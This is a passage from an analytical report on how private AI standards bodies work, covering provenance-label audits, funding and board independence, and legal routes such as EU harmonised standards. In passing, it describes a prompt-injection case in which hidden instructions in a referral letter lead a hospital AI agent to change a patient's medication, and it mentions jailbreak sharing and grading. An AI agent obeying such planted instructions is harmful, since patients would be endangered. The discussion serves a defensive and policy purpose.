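C2PA is the best place to compare promises with practice, because anyone can upload a labelled file to a social network and see what happens to the label. The Washington Post tried this in October 2025, when Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were all on C2PA's steering committee. Its journalists generated a video with OpenAI's Sora app, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms.

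The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) found that none of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a description they had to click to open. TikTok and LinkedIn had said the year before that they would use the credentials to label AI-generated video. The test used only one video, so it can't show how often each platform fails, but a working system should have passed it.

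Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test at about the same time. It published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on five platforms and found that the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The table combines its results with an analysis by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

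| Platform | Share labelled | Whose content it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All of Google's and OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but missed some of Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed some of Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% | Some of Meta's |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Most of the remaining failures at LinkedIn and Pinterest seem to come from incompatible choices about how to store and read the AI label. OpenAI and Google both put the label inside a C2PA record but use different versions of the specification, and Pinterest could read OpenAI's but not Google's. Meta puts the same label in an older type of photo metadata that LinkedIn doesn't appear to check. LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%, which is what a platform would score if it recognised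 all the content from two of the companies and none from the third, assuming the test used similar numbers of files from each.

A technical standard is supposed to prevent this sort of problem. To fix it, the IPTC proposes that AI companies add the label in both places. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, thinks platforms could implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they made it a priority. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to attach any Content Credentials to images from its own generator, even though it has a seat on C2PA's steering committee.

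In these audits, The Post checked whether the credentials survived an upload, while Indicator checked whether users saw a label. A platform can show a label based on the credentials and then delete them, which informs its own users but not anyone who downloads the file. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of C2PA's leading figures, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users.

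C2PA's conformance programme covers whether a product creates or reads credentials correctly. A phone's camera could conform fully, and its photos could still lose their credentials when customers post them. The programme's public list is therefore good evidence about products, but it doesn't reliably show what people see online.

Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI responded to the first audit by calling for "rigorous verification" of AI labels. She wanted companies to specify any technical obstacles rather than "use complexity as a shield for inaction". Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, helped fund the Partnership at its start, so it is encouraging that one of its staff publicly criticised their platforms.

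TikTok moved from general membership of C2PA to its steering committee in July 2026, and C2PA (2026) said the company would bring "deep Content Credentials implementation experience". Four months earlier, TikTok had labelled about a third of Indicator's test posts. In October the British government began trialling Content Credentials on some of its own material, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. Neither announcement shows how many credentials reach the public.

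Anyone can now upload an image or audio file to OpenAI's verification page, which checks for C2PA metadata and for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google developed. A watermark is part of the image or sound itself, so it can survive when a platform deletes the metadata. In October 2025, only OpenAI could use its detector for Sora's invisible markers. The new tool is an improvement, but it doesn't yet support video, and it recognises only content from OpenAI's own products.

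### Do companies follow CoSAI's guidance?

It is much harder to tell whether companies follow CoSAI's advice. CoSAI had more than 45 partner organisations by its first anniversary in July 2025, and Meta has since become a premier sponsor, but membership is little evidence of adoption. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025) includes endorsements from 23 members, most of which praise CoSAI's mission or the value of working together. Only VE3, a technology company, clearly says that CoSAI's work changed its own practices, and it gives no details.

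CoSAI also tracks the use of its online library to learn which guides practitioners value most. Download counts are useful for deciding what to write next, but they don't show whether companies adopt the guidance. A security manager can download the MCP guide and never open it, or might follow most of it after reading a colleague's summary, without downloading it.

Other organisations do pass on the guidance. For example, the AI Alliance's advice for businesses includes a chapter by Molloy and Wampler (2025) that summarises the MCP paper. The chapter probably helped the paper reach more developers. But it is not independent evidence that people outside CoSAI found the paper useful, because Molloy, of IBM, was one of the paper's workstream leads, and Wampler works for both IBM and the Alliance.

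### How well did companies keep their White House commitments?

The broadest comparison of what companies promised with what they did covers commitments they made to the White House, not to a standards body. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. Another eight companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

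Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the commitments, looking for public evidence that each company had met each part. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, helping users recognise AI-generated content, and letting outsiders report vulnerabilities.

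The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The weakest area was protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. Companies averaged 17% there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The scores cover only what companies disclosed, so the 11 that got zero may still have protected their models. A company has good reasons not to publish a detailed account of its defences. Some of the companies also sell products built on other developers' models, which makes it less clear what they had promised to protect. But the companies made these commitments publicly to earn trust, and two years later most had given the public no way to tell whether they were keeping this one.

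The study also doesn't show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. Many large technology companies would have protected valuable models and tested their products anyway. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to know what the companies were doing before July 2023, or compare them with similar companies that never signed.

### What could the bodies publish?

The adoption of private standards is hard to measure. Security practices are often secret, and almost any company can claim to follow a vague principle. Even a specific rule may repeat what companies already do. Security engineers were giving software as few permissions as possible long before CoSAI recommended it for AI agents, so a company that does this might have done so without the recommendation.

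Standards bodies could still publish a good deal without revealing secrets. For example, CoSAI could turn its MCP guide into 20 or 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company keeps a list of every MCP server it runs. Sponsors could answer them each year, and an outside auditor could check a random sample. CoSAI could start with the companies on its own board. If they don't follow the guidance they approved, it might be too expensive to follow, or they might not take it very seriously.

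C2PA could run Indicator's test every few months, posting the same labelled files on each major platform and reporting how many kept their credentials and how many had a visible label. Some steering committee members would look bad, which may be why journalists have had to do this work. MLCommons could list the date and exact version of every model it grades, and name any developer that declines to have a new model tested.

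The Frontier Model Forum could publish aggregate figures after a delay, such as how many jailbreaks members shared in a year, how many worked on another member's model, and how long the typical company took to block them. A raw count would not distinguish a trivial trick from a method for obtaining weapons instructions, but the Forum has already proposed a rating system that could. The system grades jailbreaks by how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the technique works and how easy it is to use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

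With those ratings, the Forum could report how quickly its members fix the worst jailbreaks without describing any of them. An average across all six companies would reveal little about any one company, so separate figures would be more useful to customers and governments. But the board would have to approve publishing those figures, and the companies that would look slowest have seats on it.

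## Who pays, and how independent can the board be?

The companies on a standards body's board often fund it too. Members' fees provide nearly all of the Frontier Model Forum's income, while Partnership on AI gets about half of its money from companies and half from philanthropy. Funding a body doesn't automatically give a company control of it, but the people who run the body know which donors it depends on.

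### Two budgets

The Frontier Model Forum had operating revenue of $2 million in its first financial year, which ended in June 2024, and $3 million in its second, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Almost all of the first year's money came from membership dues. Siviq's *Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 6*, a copy of the data in the Forum's tax return, lists $2,000,000 in dues, $1,094 in miscellaneous income and $2 from investments.

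The annual report doesn't give the fee, but the totals fit a flat charge of $500,000 per company. The four founding members would have paid $2 million, and six members would have paid $3 million after Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. At the end of its first year, the Forum was still owed exactly $500,000, which looks like one company's unpaid bill.

The Forum's website describes its board only in general terms, but the annual report names six directors, one from each member. Most work in policy, public affairs or governance, including Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at Anthropic, and Sasha Baker, head of national security policy at OpenAI. Another director, Microsoft's Natasha Crampton, is also on Partnership on AI's board.

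The AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research, has its own money, which the Forum puts at $12 million, four times the Forum's yearly revenue. The four founding companies contributed, as did the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, used to run the fund and acted as an intermediary between the companies and the researchers. Now the Forum manages it, so some of the companies whose models are being studied also oversee the organisation that pays the researchers.

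Partnership on AI is larger, with revenue of $9.0 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, which compiles its tax returns. Contributions made up 93% of this, and rent brought in another $523,000.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
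| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

The Partnership's expenses exceeded its revenue for five years in a row, by a total of $7.3 million. American accounting rules generally count a multi-year grant as revenue when the donor promises it, and the founding companies' grants ran for several years, so the Partnership may have planned to spend money it had already recorded as revenue. But by the end of 2023 its net assets had fallen by more than half from their peak, and it needed either new money or a smaller budget. Revenue rose by 40% in 2024.

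The Partnership on AI reported that 53% of its 2025 revenue came from companies and 47% from philanthropy, but it gave no dollar total. If the same shares applied to its 2024 contributions, companies would have given about $4.4 million and philanthropic donors about $3.9 million. The split depends on how the Partnership classifies organisations such as Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, which is listed as a Partner separately from Google.

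### How money can influence a board without instructions

If the Forum's six members pay equal fees, losing one would cut its income by a sixth. Partnership on AI has more donors, but salaries took almost two-thirds of its spending in 2024, so losing a large donor could soon lead to layoffs. A manager deciding how strongly to criticize a donor would know this without being told. These contributions are trivial to Google or Microsoft, and either company could stop paying without losing any service it depends on. Resigning publicly might embarrass the company, so it would be more likely to put pressure on the body by giving less or quietly not renewing.

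Money also affects which subjects a body studies. The Forum's four workstreams cover biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems and companies' own safety frameworks. None of them is about job losses, privacy or discrimination. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn that the public will distrust a body whose tests cover the worries of industry and the security services but ignore the public's. A narrow agenda can be a sensible use of a small budget, but it also means that a body can publish accurate, demanding work for years without addressing the questions its funders would least like to discuss.

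Companies also supply much of the expertise. Nguyen and colleagues note that the ability to test frontier models has increasingly moved into the private sector. A small non-profit may have to borrow engineers from its members or hire people who hope to work for one later. But taking a job at a company doesn't always make people loyal to it. Steven Adler and Carroll Wainwright, both listed as staff on the Partnership's early tax returns, went on to work at OpenAI and later publicly criticised its approach to safety.

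Companies may influence evaluators more by controlling access to their models than by providing money. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. An evaluator that finds a new model unusually good at deceiving its users may need the company's permission to publish the details. It will also want to test the next model, so it has a reason to be tactful even if its income is secure.

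#### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from Partnership on AI in October 2020. It said in its resignation letter that it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also felt that civil society's role in the organisation was shrinking. The two had also come to disagree on policy, since Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance.

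A balanced board can't solve the problem the letter described, because the Partnership can't make Amazon or Facebook follow its recommendations. It has since started requiring organisations that support its framework for synthetic media (AI-generated or AI-altered content) to write case studies of how they apply it. The Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 16 of these, including ones from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Companies therefore have to explain some of their practices publicly, although they choose which case to describe.

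In its 2025 report, the Partnership thanked the ACLU, Article 19 and the AI Now Institute among its Partners, but not Access Now. Other critics of the industry evidently still find membership worthwhile. When a group like Access Now leaves, the body loses credibility and a source of criticism, but it can still pay its staff. Losing a major corporate donor can threaten the payroll, so managers have a stronger financial reason to keep the companies happy.

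### Which safeguards protect a board?

Tax returns are a poor guide to whether a board is independent of its funders. The Forum reported that four of its five voting directors were independent in its first year, even though each member company appoints one director. Independence on the form depends mainly on whether directors take pay from the non-profit or do business with it, so a director whose employer funds the non-profit can still count as independent. The fifth director, who didn't count, was presumably Chris Meserole, the salaried executive director and the only one who didn't work for an AI company.

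The Partnership on AI requires its primary corporate funding to come as unearmarked gifts, so a company can't direct that money to a convenient project or withhold it from an awkward one. But the company can still review what the Partnership published this year before deciding how much to give next year. A multi-year commitment would delay that decision. Philanthropic donors may have more say than companies over which subjects the Partnership works on. In May 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, a philanthropic initiative, for work on AI transparency and accountability.

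An equal split of board seats stops company directors from outvoting everyone else, but it doesn't mean both sides contribute equally to the budget. If company directors lose a vote, their employers still decide how much to donate. The non-profit directors may also work for organisations that take money from the same companies, or for foundations that fund the body. For example, the Partnership's directors in 2024 included Lori McGlinchey of the Ford Foundation. A foundation has different interests from Microsoft, but as a grant-maker it is also in a different position from a small campaign group.

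Term limits can keep a director from becoming too close to the staff or too comfortable with the sponsors. Without strict limits, people can stay a long time. Francesca Rossi of IBM and Jerremy Holland of Apple appear on every Partnership on AI return from 2017 to 2024, the last of which is its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026). But when a company's delegate reaches the limit, the company can send a colleague, who can read the old files and ask for advice, whereas an academic who leaves may take years of knowledge with them. Term limits could therefore weaken the outsiders more than the companies, unless they also apply to the organisation holding the seat.

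Published minutes would show outsiders when a board dropped a subject and who voted to drop it. The Forum told the tax authorities that it documents its board meetings, but the form has no question about whether outsiders can read the records. Minutes also leave out whatever directors settle by phone beforehand, and publishing every remark might push more of the discussion into those calls. A short public record of decisions, votes and conflicts of interest would avoid some of that problem. Staff who see improper pressure also need a safe way to report it. The Forum's first return recorded no written whistleblower policy, though the Forum had barely started hiring and may have adopted one since.

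Outside organisations, such as a university association or a government agency, could appoint some of the independent directors and have the sole power to remove them. Sponsors then couldn't pick a friendly professor or drop one who became difficult, but the appointing organisation might still choose a political ally or a retired executive. Directors may also acquire conflicts of interest after they are appointed. Nguyen and colleagues describe this concern about "composition drift" at FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, where public representatives outnumber industry ones.

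### Two Supreme Court cases on conflicts of interest

Recusal means staying out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. The US Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) involved a conflict that a simple recusal rule might have missed.

The Society is a non-profit, and most American states had written its boiler safety code into law. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs too low. Hydrolevel sold a competing device with a time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important customer. John James, a vice-president at McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the Society's subcommittee for the part of the code that covered these devices. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T.R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking the Society whether a device with a delay would satisfy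 the code.

The Society's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted a reply suggesting that a device like Hydrolevel's would be unsafe. McDonnell & Miller used the reply to discourage customers from buying one. The Court ruled six to three that the Society was liable under antitrust law. The Society had not approved the scheme or gained from it, but its volunteers had appeared to speak for it, and it was best placed to stop them from abusing its reputation.

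A rule barring members from questions that affect their own employers would have kept James from writing the reply, but it would not have stopped Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer. A stronger rule would also have disqualified anyone who had discussed the question privately with an interested company, and required that the draft go to someone outside the subcommittee. In AI security, a company that sells scanning tools could similarly ask a consortium whether a competitor's method meets its guidance, and a friendly committee member could write the answer.

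The second case, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), involved the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes a widely adopted electrical code. Indian Head wanted the code to permit plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. An expert panel had approved the change, but the Association's members still had to vote on it at their annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the Association and vote against it. Some of the recruits worked in parts of Allied Tube that had nothing to do with electrical products. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and attendance, and the proposal lost 394 to 390.

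The Association's board found that the steel companies had got around its rules but had not broken them. Allied Tube argued that antitrust law did not apply because it was in effect lobbying the governments that would later adopt the code. The Supreme Court rejected this defence by seven votes to two, ruling that a company with an economic interest is not exempt when it helps set a private association's standard by packing the vote.

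Some AI consortia openly sell votes. At CoSAI's published rates, a large company could in theory pay the dues of 24 friendly universities for the price of its own sponsorship. There's no sign that anyone has tried this. A consortium could make this harder by asking each new sponsor who is paying its dues and by grouping voters who share a funder.

Both lawsuits began with a competitor that had lost sales, which limits how much antitrust law can protect the public. If all the leading AI developers agreed on a weak test for biological risks, none of them would have a reason to sue. People harmed by a badly tested model would struggle to bring an antitrust case, because their injury would have little to do with competition. The cases give a standards body good reasons to treat companies fairly, but not necessarily to set a standard high enough to protect the public.

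### Could someone other than industry pay?

Vinh Nguyen and two colleagues want to divide the work according to who pays for it. Their article appeared in July 2026, when Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the White House were both considering a FINRA-style body for frontier AI. Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and co-author Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the US standards agency, NIST.

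| Work | Who would pay or do it |
|---|---|
| Safety specifications, which define "safe" and "tested" | Only non-industry money would pay |
| Shared test infrastructure | AI companies would pay, perhaps through MLCommons |
| Evaluation of models | Public-interest institutions would do it, such as RAND working with the Center for Democracy & Technology |

Under this plan, AI companies could pay for a secure computer system on which every evaluator runs the same tests, but they could not pay the people who decide which results count as safe. Companies would also sign a single multi-year agreement promising both money and access to their models, including those they use only internally, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

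Companies that fund their own evaluators have been compared to bond issuers that pay credit-rating agencies. A company or bank that wants to sell a bond pays an agency such as Moody's to estimate how likely it is to repay. Investors rely on the rating, but the issuer is the agency's customer and can take its next bond to a competitor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their highest rating to huge numbers of securities built from risky mortgages. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Bad models and optimism about house prices contributed to these ratings, as did the payment system.

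The comparison with rating agencies fits best where an AI developer can choose and pay its own auditor. It is weaker for a single standards body that charges its members equal annual fees, because no member can take its model to a more lenient competitor. But the members could still agree to cut the body's budget, or support a new body with easier tests. AI evaluators may also get less feedback than rating agencies. The bad ratings eventually became obvious when thousands of homeowners missed their payments, but a weak test for a rare catastrophe could go unnoticed for years.

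Writing specifications is probably cheap enough for the plan to work. Partnership on AI, which does much more than write specifications, spent $8.4 million in 2024, and the Forum's revenue was $3 million in the year to June 2025. Governments and foundations could afford a body of that size to write specifications. Large-scale testing needs expensive computers and specialist staff, so it makes sense to ask the companies to pay for it.

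It would be hard to decide which money is neutral. Nguyen and colleagues want "no dollar generated by an AI company" to influence the specifications. But Jaan Tallinn, one of the AI Safety Fund's philanthropic donors, was an early investor in Anthropic, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which Nguyen and colleagues suggest as an evaluator, accepts donations from technology companies. A government grant avoids these industry ties but could disappear after an election. Several donors with different interests, each giving a limited share for a fixed number of years, would probably be safer than a single source that everyone considers neutral.

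Industry money for infrastructure could also influence the specifications indirectly. If companies build good tools for measuring hacking skills but none for measuring how well a model manipulates people, the specification body will find it much easier to require a hacking test than a manipulation test. The body would need its own budget to commission tools that the companies didn't choose to build.

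### The AI Trust and Security Consortium

A new standards body can call itself independent before anyone outside knows how it works. The AI Trust and Security Consortium launched on 11 August 2026 as an "independent, peer-governed standards initiative for enterprise AI". Trust3 AI, a company that sells software for governing AI, issued the launch release, *AI Trust and Security Consortium (AITSC) Launches to Set Peer-Defined Standards* (2026).

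According to the consultancy Enterprise DNA's (2026) summary of the plan, the consortium will have at most 50 members, all executives responsible for AI governance, security or privacy at their organisations. They will write model designs, security controls and reporting templates for company boards, and will share confidential information about incidents and how well vendors' products perform. The three named founders are Ulf Mattsson, who founded the data-security company Protegrity; Lori Higham, president of Secure Cloud Provider; and Maggie Amato, a security executive formerly at Salesforce and Dell.

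Enterprise DNA's summary stresses that the consortium is not a showcase for vendors, but it doesn't mention Trust3 AI. It also doesn't name a board, bylaws, a legal form or a source of funding. It calls the consortium's structure "designed correctly" but gives little evidence, and Enterprise DNA itself sells AI governance services.

A company in Trust3 AI's business would benefit from regular contact with 50 potential customers, and even more from seeing their confidential reports on its competitors. Trust3 AI may only have helped some security executives publicise their project. But the term "peer-governed" doesn't rule out a larger role, because members could write every document while a vendor owned the name, employed the staff and chose who got in. The Frontier Model Forum more candidly calls itself "industry-supported".

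A security chief thinking of joining could ask who selects the 50 members, who can remove the founders, and whether anyone at Trust3 AI can read the incident reports. The consortium has not published the answers, so the only support for its independence is a claim in a vendor's press release.

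## How do private AI standards work alongside law and government?

A company can ignore a private AI standard without breaking any law, but it may lose a contract, an insurance policy or a lawsuit as a result. Legislators, regulators, courts and customers can attach consequences to a standard in six main ways, whether a consortium or a formal standards organisation wrote it.

| Route | Who gives the standard force | What a company risks by ignoring it |
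|---|---|---|
| Citation in a law or contract | A legislature or a buyer | A penalty or a lost sale |
| Presumption of conformity | The European Commission | Having to prove compliance another way |
| Code of practice | A regulator | More questions from the regulator |
| Safe harbour | A legislature | Losing a defence in court |
| Evidence of reasonable care | A judge or jury | A finding of negligence |
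| Insurance terms | An insurer | A higher premium or no cover |

### Laws, contracts, courts and insurers

A law can name a standard, as many American states did with the boiler code, or describe the kind of standard that qualifies. California did the latter in AB 853, a law from October 2025. From January 2027, large online platforms must check content for provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, and they may not knowingly remove that data where keeping it is feasible. The law doesn't name C2PA, but C2PA's Content Credentials are the obvious candidate. If they qualify, the platforms that deleted them in The Washington Post's test would have a legal reason to keep them.

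SB 53, another California law from 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they incorporate industry best practices. A developer could cite the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, which it remains free to reject. But the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, so a voluntary practice becomes binding once the developer includes it in its framework.

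Buyers can do the same by contract. Suppose the bank from the start of this report agrees to buy the invoice-paying agent if the seller follows the Coalition for Secure AI's guide to the Model Context Protocol. The contract would have to list the required defences, because the guide leaves companies so many choices that "follow the guide" would be hard to enforce. If the seller then skips a listed defence, the bank can cancel or sue.

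Under a 1995 US law, federal agencies must prefer voluntary consensus standards to ones they write themselves, where practical, including when they buy products and services. Under federal guidance, these standards should come from an open and balanced process with a right of appeal, and ANSI's criteria are similar. A document that only sponsors can approve might not qualify as a voluntary consensus standard, although agencies may still choose to use it.

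A safe harbour protects a company from some legal claims if it follows a recognised framework. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business sued over a data breach has a defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to one of several frameworks, including the controls of the Center for Internet Security, a private non-profit. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 applies a similar idea to AI. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the generative AI profile published by NIST, the US standards agency, or with another recognised framework.

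These laws reward companies for preparing before anything goes wrong. They also make the choice of framework very important, because a company may get the same protection for following a weak framework as for following a demanding one.

Voluntary standards can matter in court even without a safe harbour. To prove negligence, an injured person has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a referral letter, and a hospital's AI agent reads them and changes a patient's medication. The Coalition for Secure AI's guide warns of this kind of attack, so the patient's lawyer could use the guide to show that the developer should have known about the danger.

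In the United States, courts usually treat a private standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but a company that follows one can still lose a lawsuit. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio that could have received the weather warnings, and few tug owners supplied one. The court held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could apply the same reasoning to AI companies that agreed on a weak test. But plaintiffs can use a demanding standard against the companies that wrote it, which gives those companies a reason to keep its wording vague.

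Insurers can require a company to meet a standard before they cover it, or charge it less if it has a certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, combines its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, with audits and insurance. Because an insurer pays the claims, it has a financial interest in a standard that prevents losses, which an auditor paid only for the certificate may lack. But that interest stops at the policy's limit, so an insurer that can lose at most $50 million has little reason to pay for research into a disaster that would cost $50 billion.

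### The EU's harmonised standards

If the seller adapts its agent to decide who gets a loan in the European Union, the AI Act classes the agent as high-risk. Article 17 then requires the seller to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. The Act lists what these procedures must cover and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards.

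The process starts with a request from the European Commission. In May 2023 it asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists these areas, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission issued a revised request in 2025, after the Act became law.

A joint committee of the two organisations, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Experts apply through their national standards bodies and write the drafts in working groups. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they do not draft or vote. Each text then goes to a public enquiry, where the national bodies and other interested parties can comment. The national bodies normally then hold a formal vote.

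The European Commission then decides whether the finished standard does what the Act requires. In a February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the EU's Ombudsman, the Commission said its own staff would do this and would judge, among other things, whether the tests in a standard are reproducible. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

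Citing a standard creates a presumption of conformity. If a seller follows the cited standard, the authorities must presume that the seller meets the matching parts of the Act unless they prove otherwise.

#### Why an ISO certificate was not enough

The bank might well have asked the seller for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that already existed. The Commission ruled that the standard did not satisfy Article 17, partly because it covers risks to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. A lender using ISO's definition of risk could weigh unfair rejections against the profit from a cheaper system.

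*Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that large American technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 as the European standard. Committee members eventually agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line and keep what fitted the Act. The group says the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

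The replacement, EN 18286, is the first standard to complete the route. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework, for any sector, for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. It helps the seller only with Article 17, so a company with excellent procedures could still build a lending model that breaks the Act's rules on data or accuracy.

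#### The timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the original target |
| October 2025 | They adopt emergency measures to speed up drafting |
| 12 July 2026 | They adopt EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | An amending law takes effect and postpones the high-risk rules |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 gains legal effect through citation |
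| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Euronews (2025) reported the first delay in April 2025, when CEN and CENELEC moved the expected date for the standards to 2026. Most of the high-risk rules were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, which would have left companies with duties but almost no standards for meeting them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new fixed dates. These are 16 months later for stand-alone systems and one year later for AI built into regulated products, whose rules had been due in August 2027. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates EN 18286's citation to almost three and a half years after the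 Commission's first request.

Under the emergency measures announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in the work would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, the organisations could skip the formal vote and hold any comments for the next version. The drawback was that a consumer group could point out a real flaw during the enquiry and the flawed text could still take legal effect.

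The changes were contentious inside the committee too. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated debates among hundreds of experts about working methods, participation rules and governance. The organisations said the measures were temporary and that the working groups would still see every draft.

### How many JTC 21 members work for companies?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory tried to make one. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others described as members, and checked sources such as conference biographies. It found 143 people.

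| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together had 78 members, or 55%. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list. The count relies on what people say about themselves online, and the group could not confirm every membership. Consultants may also advertise their committee work more than civil servants do, which would inflate the consultants' share.

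The list was also incomplete. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, and CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports that over 300 attended a committee meeting in May 2025. The 143 people would be less than half of the larger figure.

The committee's own survey, which began in March 2025, gave a different result. According to the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's members. In January 2025, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. Membership may have changed, or the survey may have counted self-employed consultants as independent. Outsiders cannot check because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

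Even an accurate headcount would miss some of the influence multinationals have, because a company can join the national standards body of every country where it has an office, and national delegations cast the votes. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that seven people from different countries had voiced similar opinions and turned out to share a line manager. The group also found that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. Delegation leaders must present the position their national body agreed on, but they help shape it.

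The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. The European Trade Union Confederation, for example, receives an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, not only those for AI. These organisations have no vote, but they have some influence. The small-business organisation runs the working group on quality and risk management, and consumer experts helped draft EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

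Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the standard-setting process was too secret for rules with legal effect. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to harmonised standards once they are part of EU law. The Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether this right of access also covers minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argued that it doesn't, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited.

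The European Ombudsman's inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, according to the case record for the European Commission's reply (2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission may have followed the existing rules, but those rules still prevent the public from finding out who employs the people writing its standards.

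### A code of practice for general-purpose models

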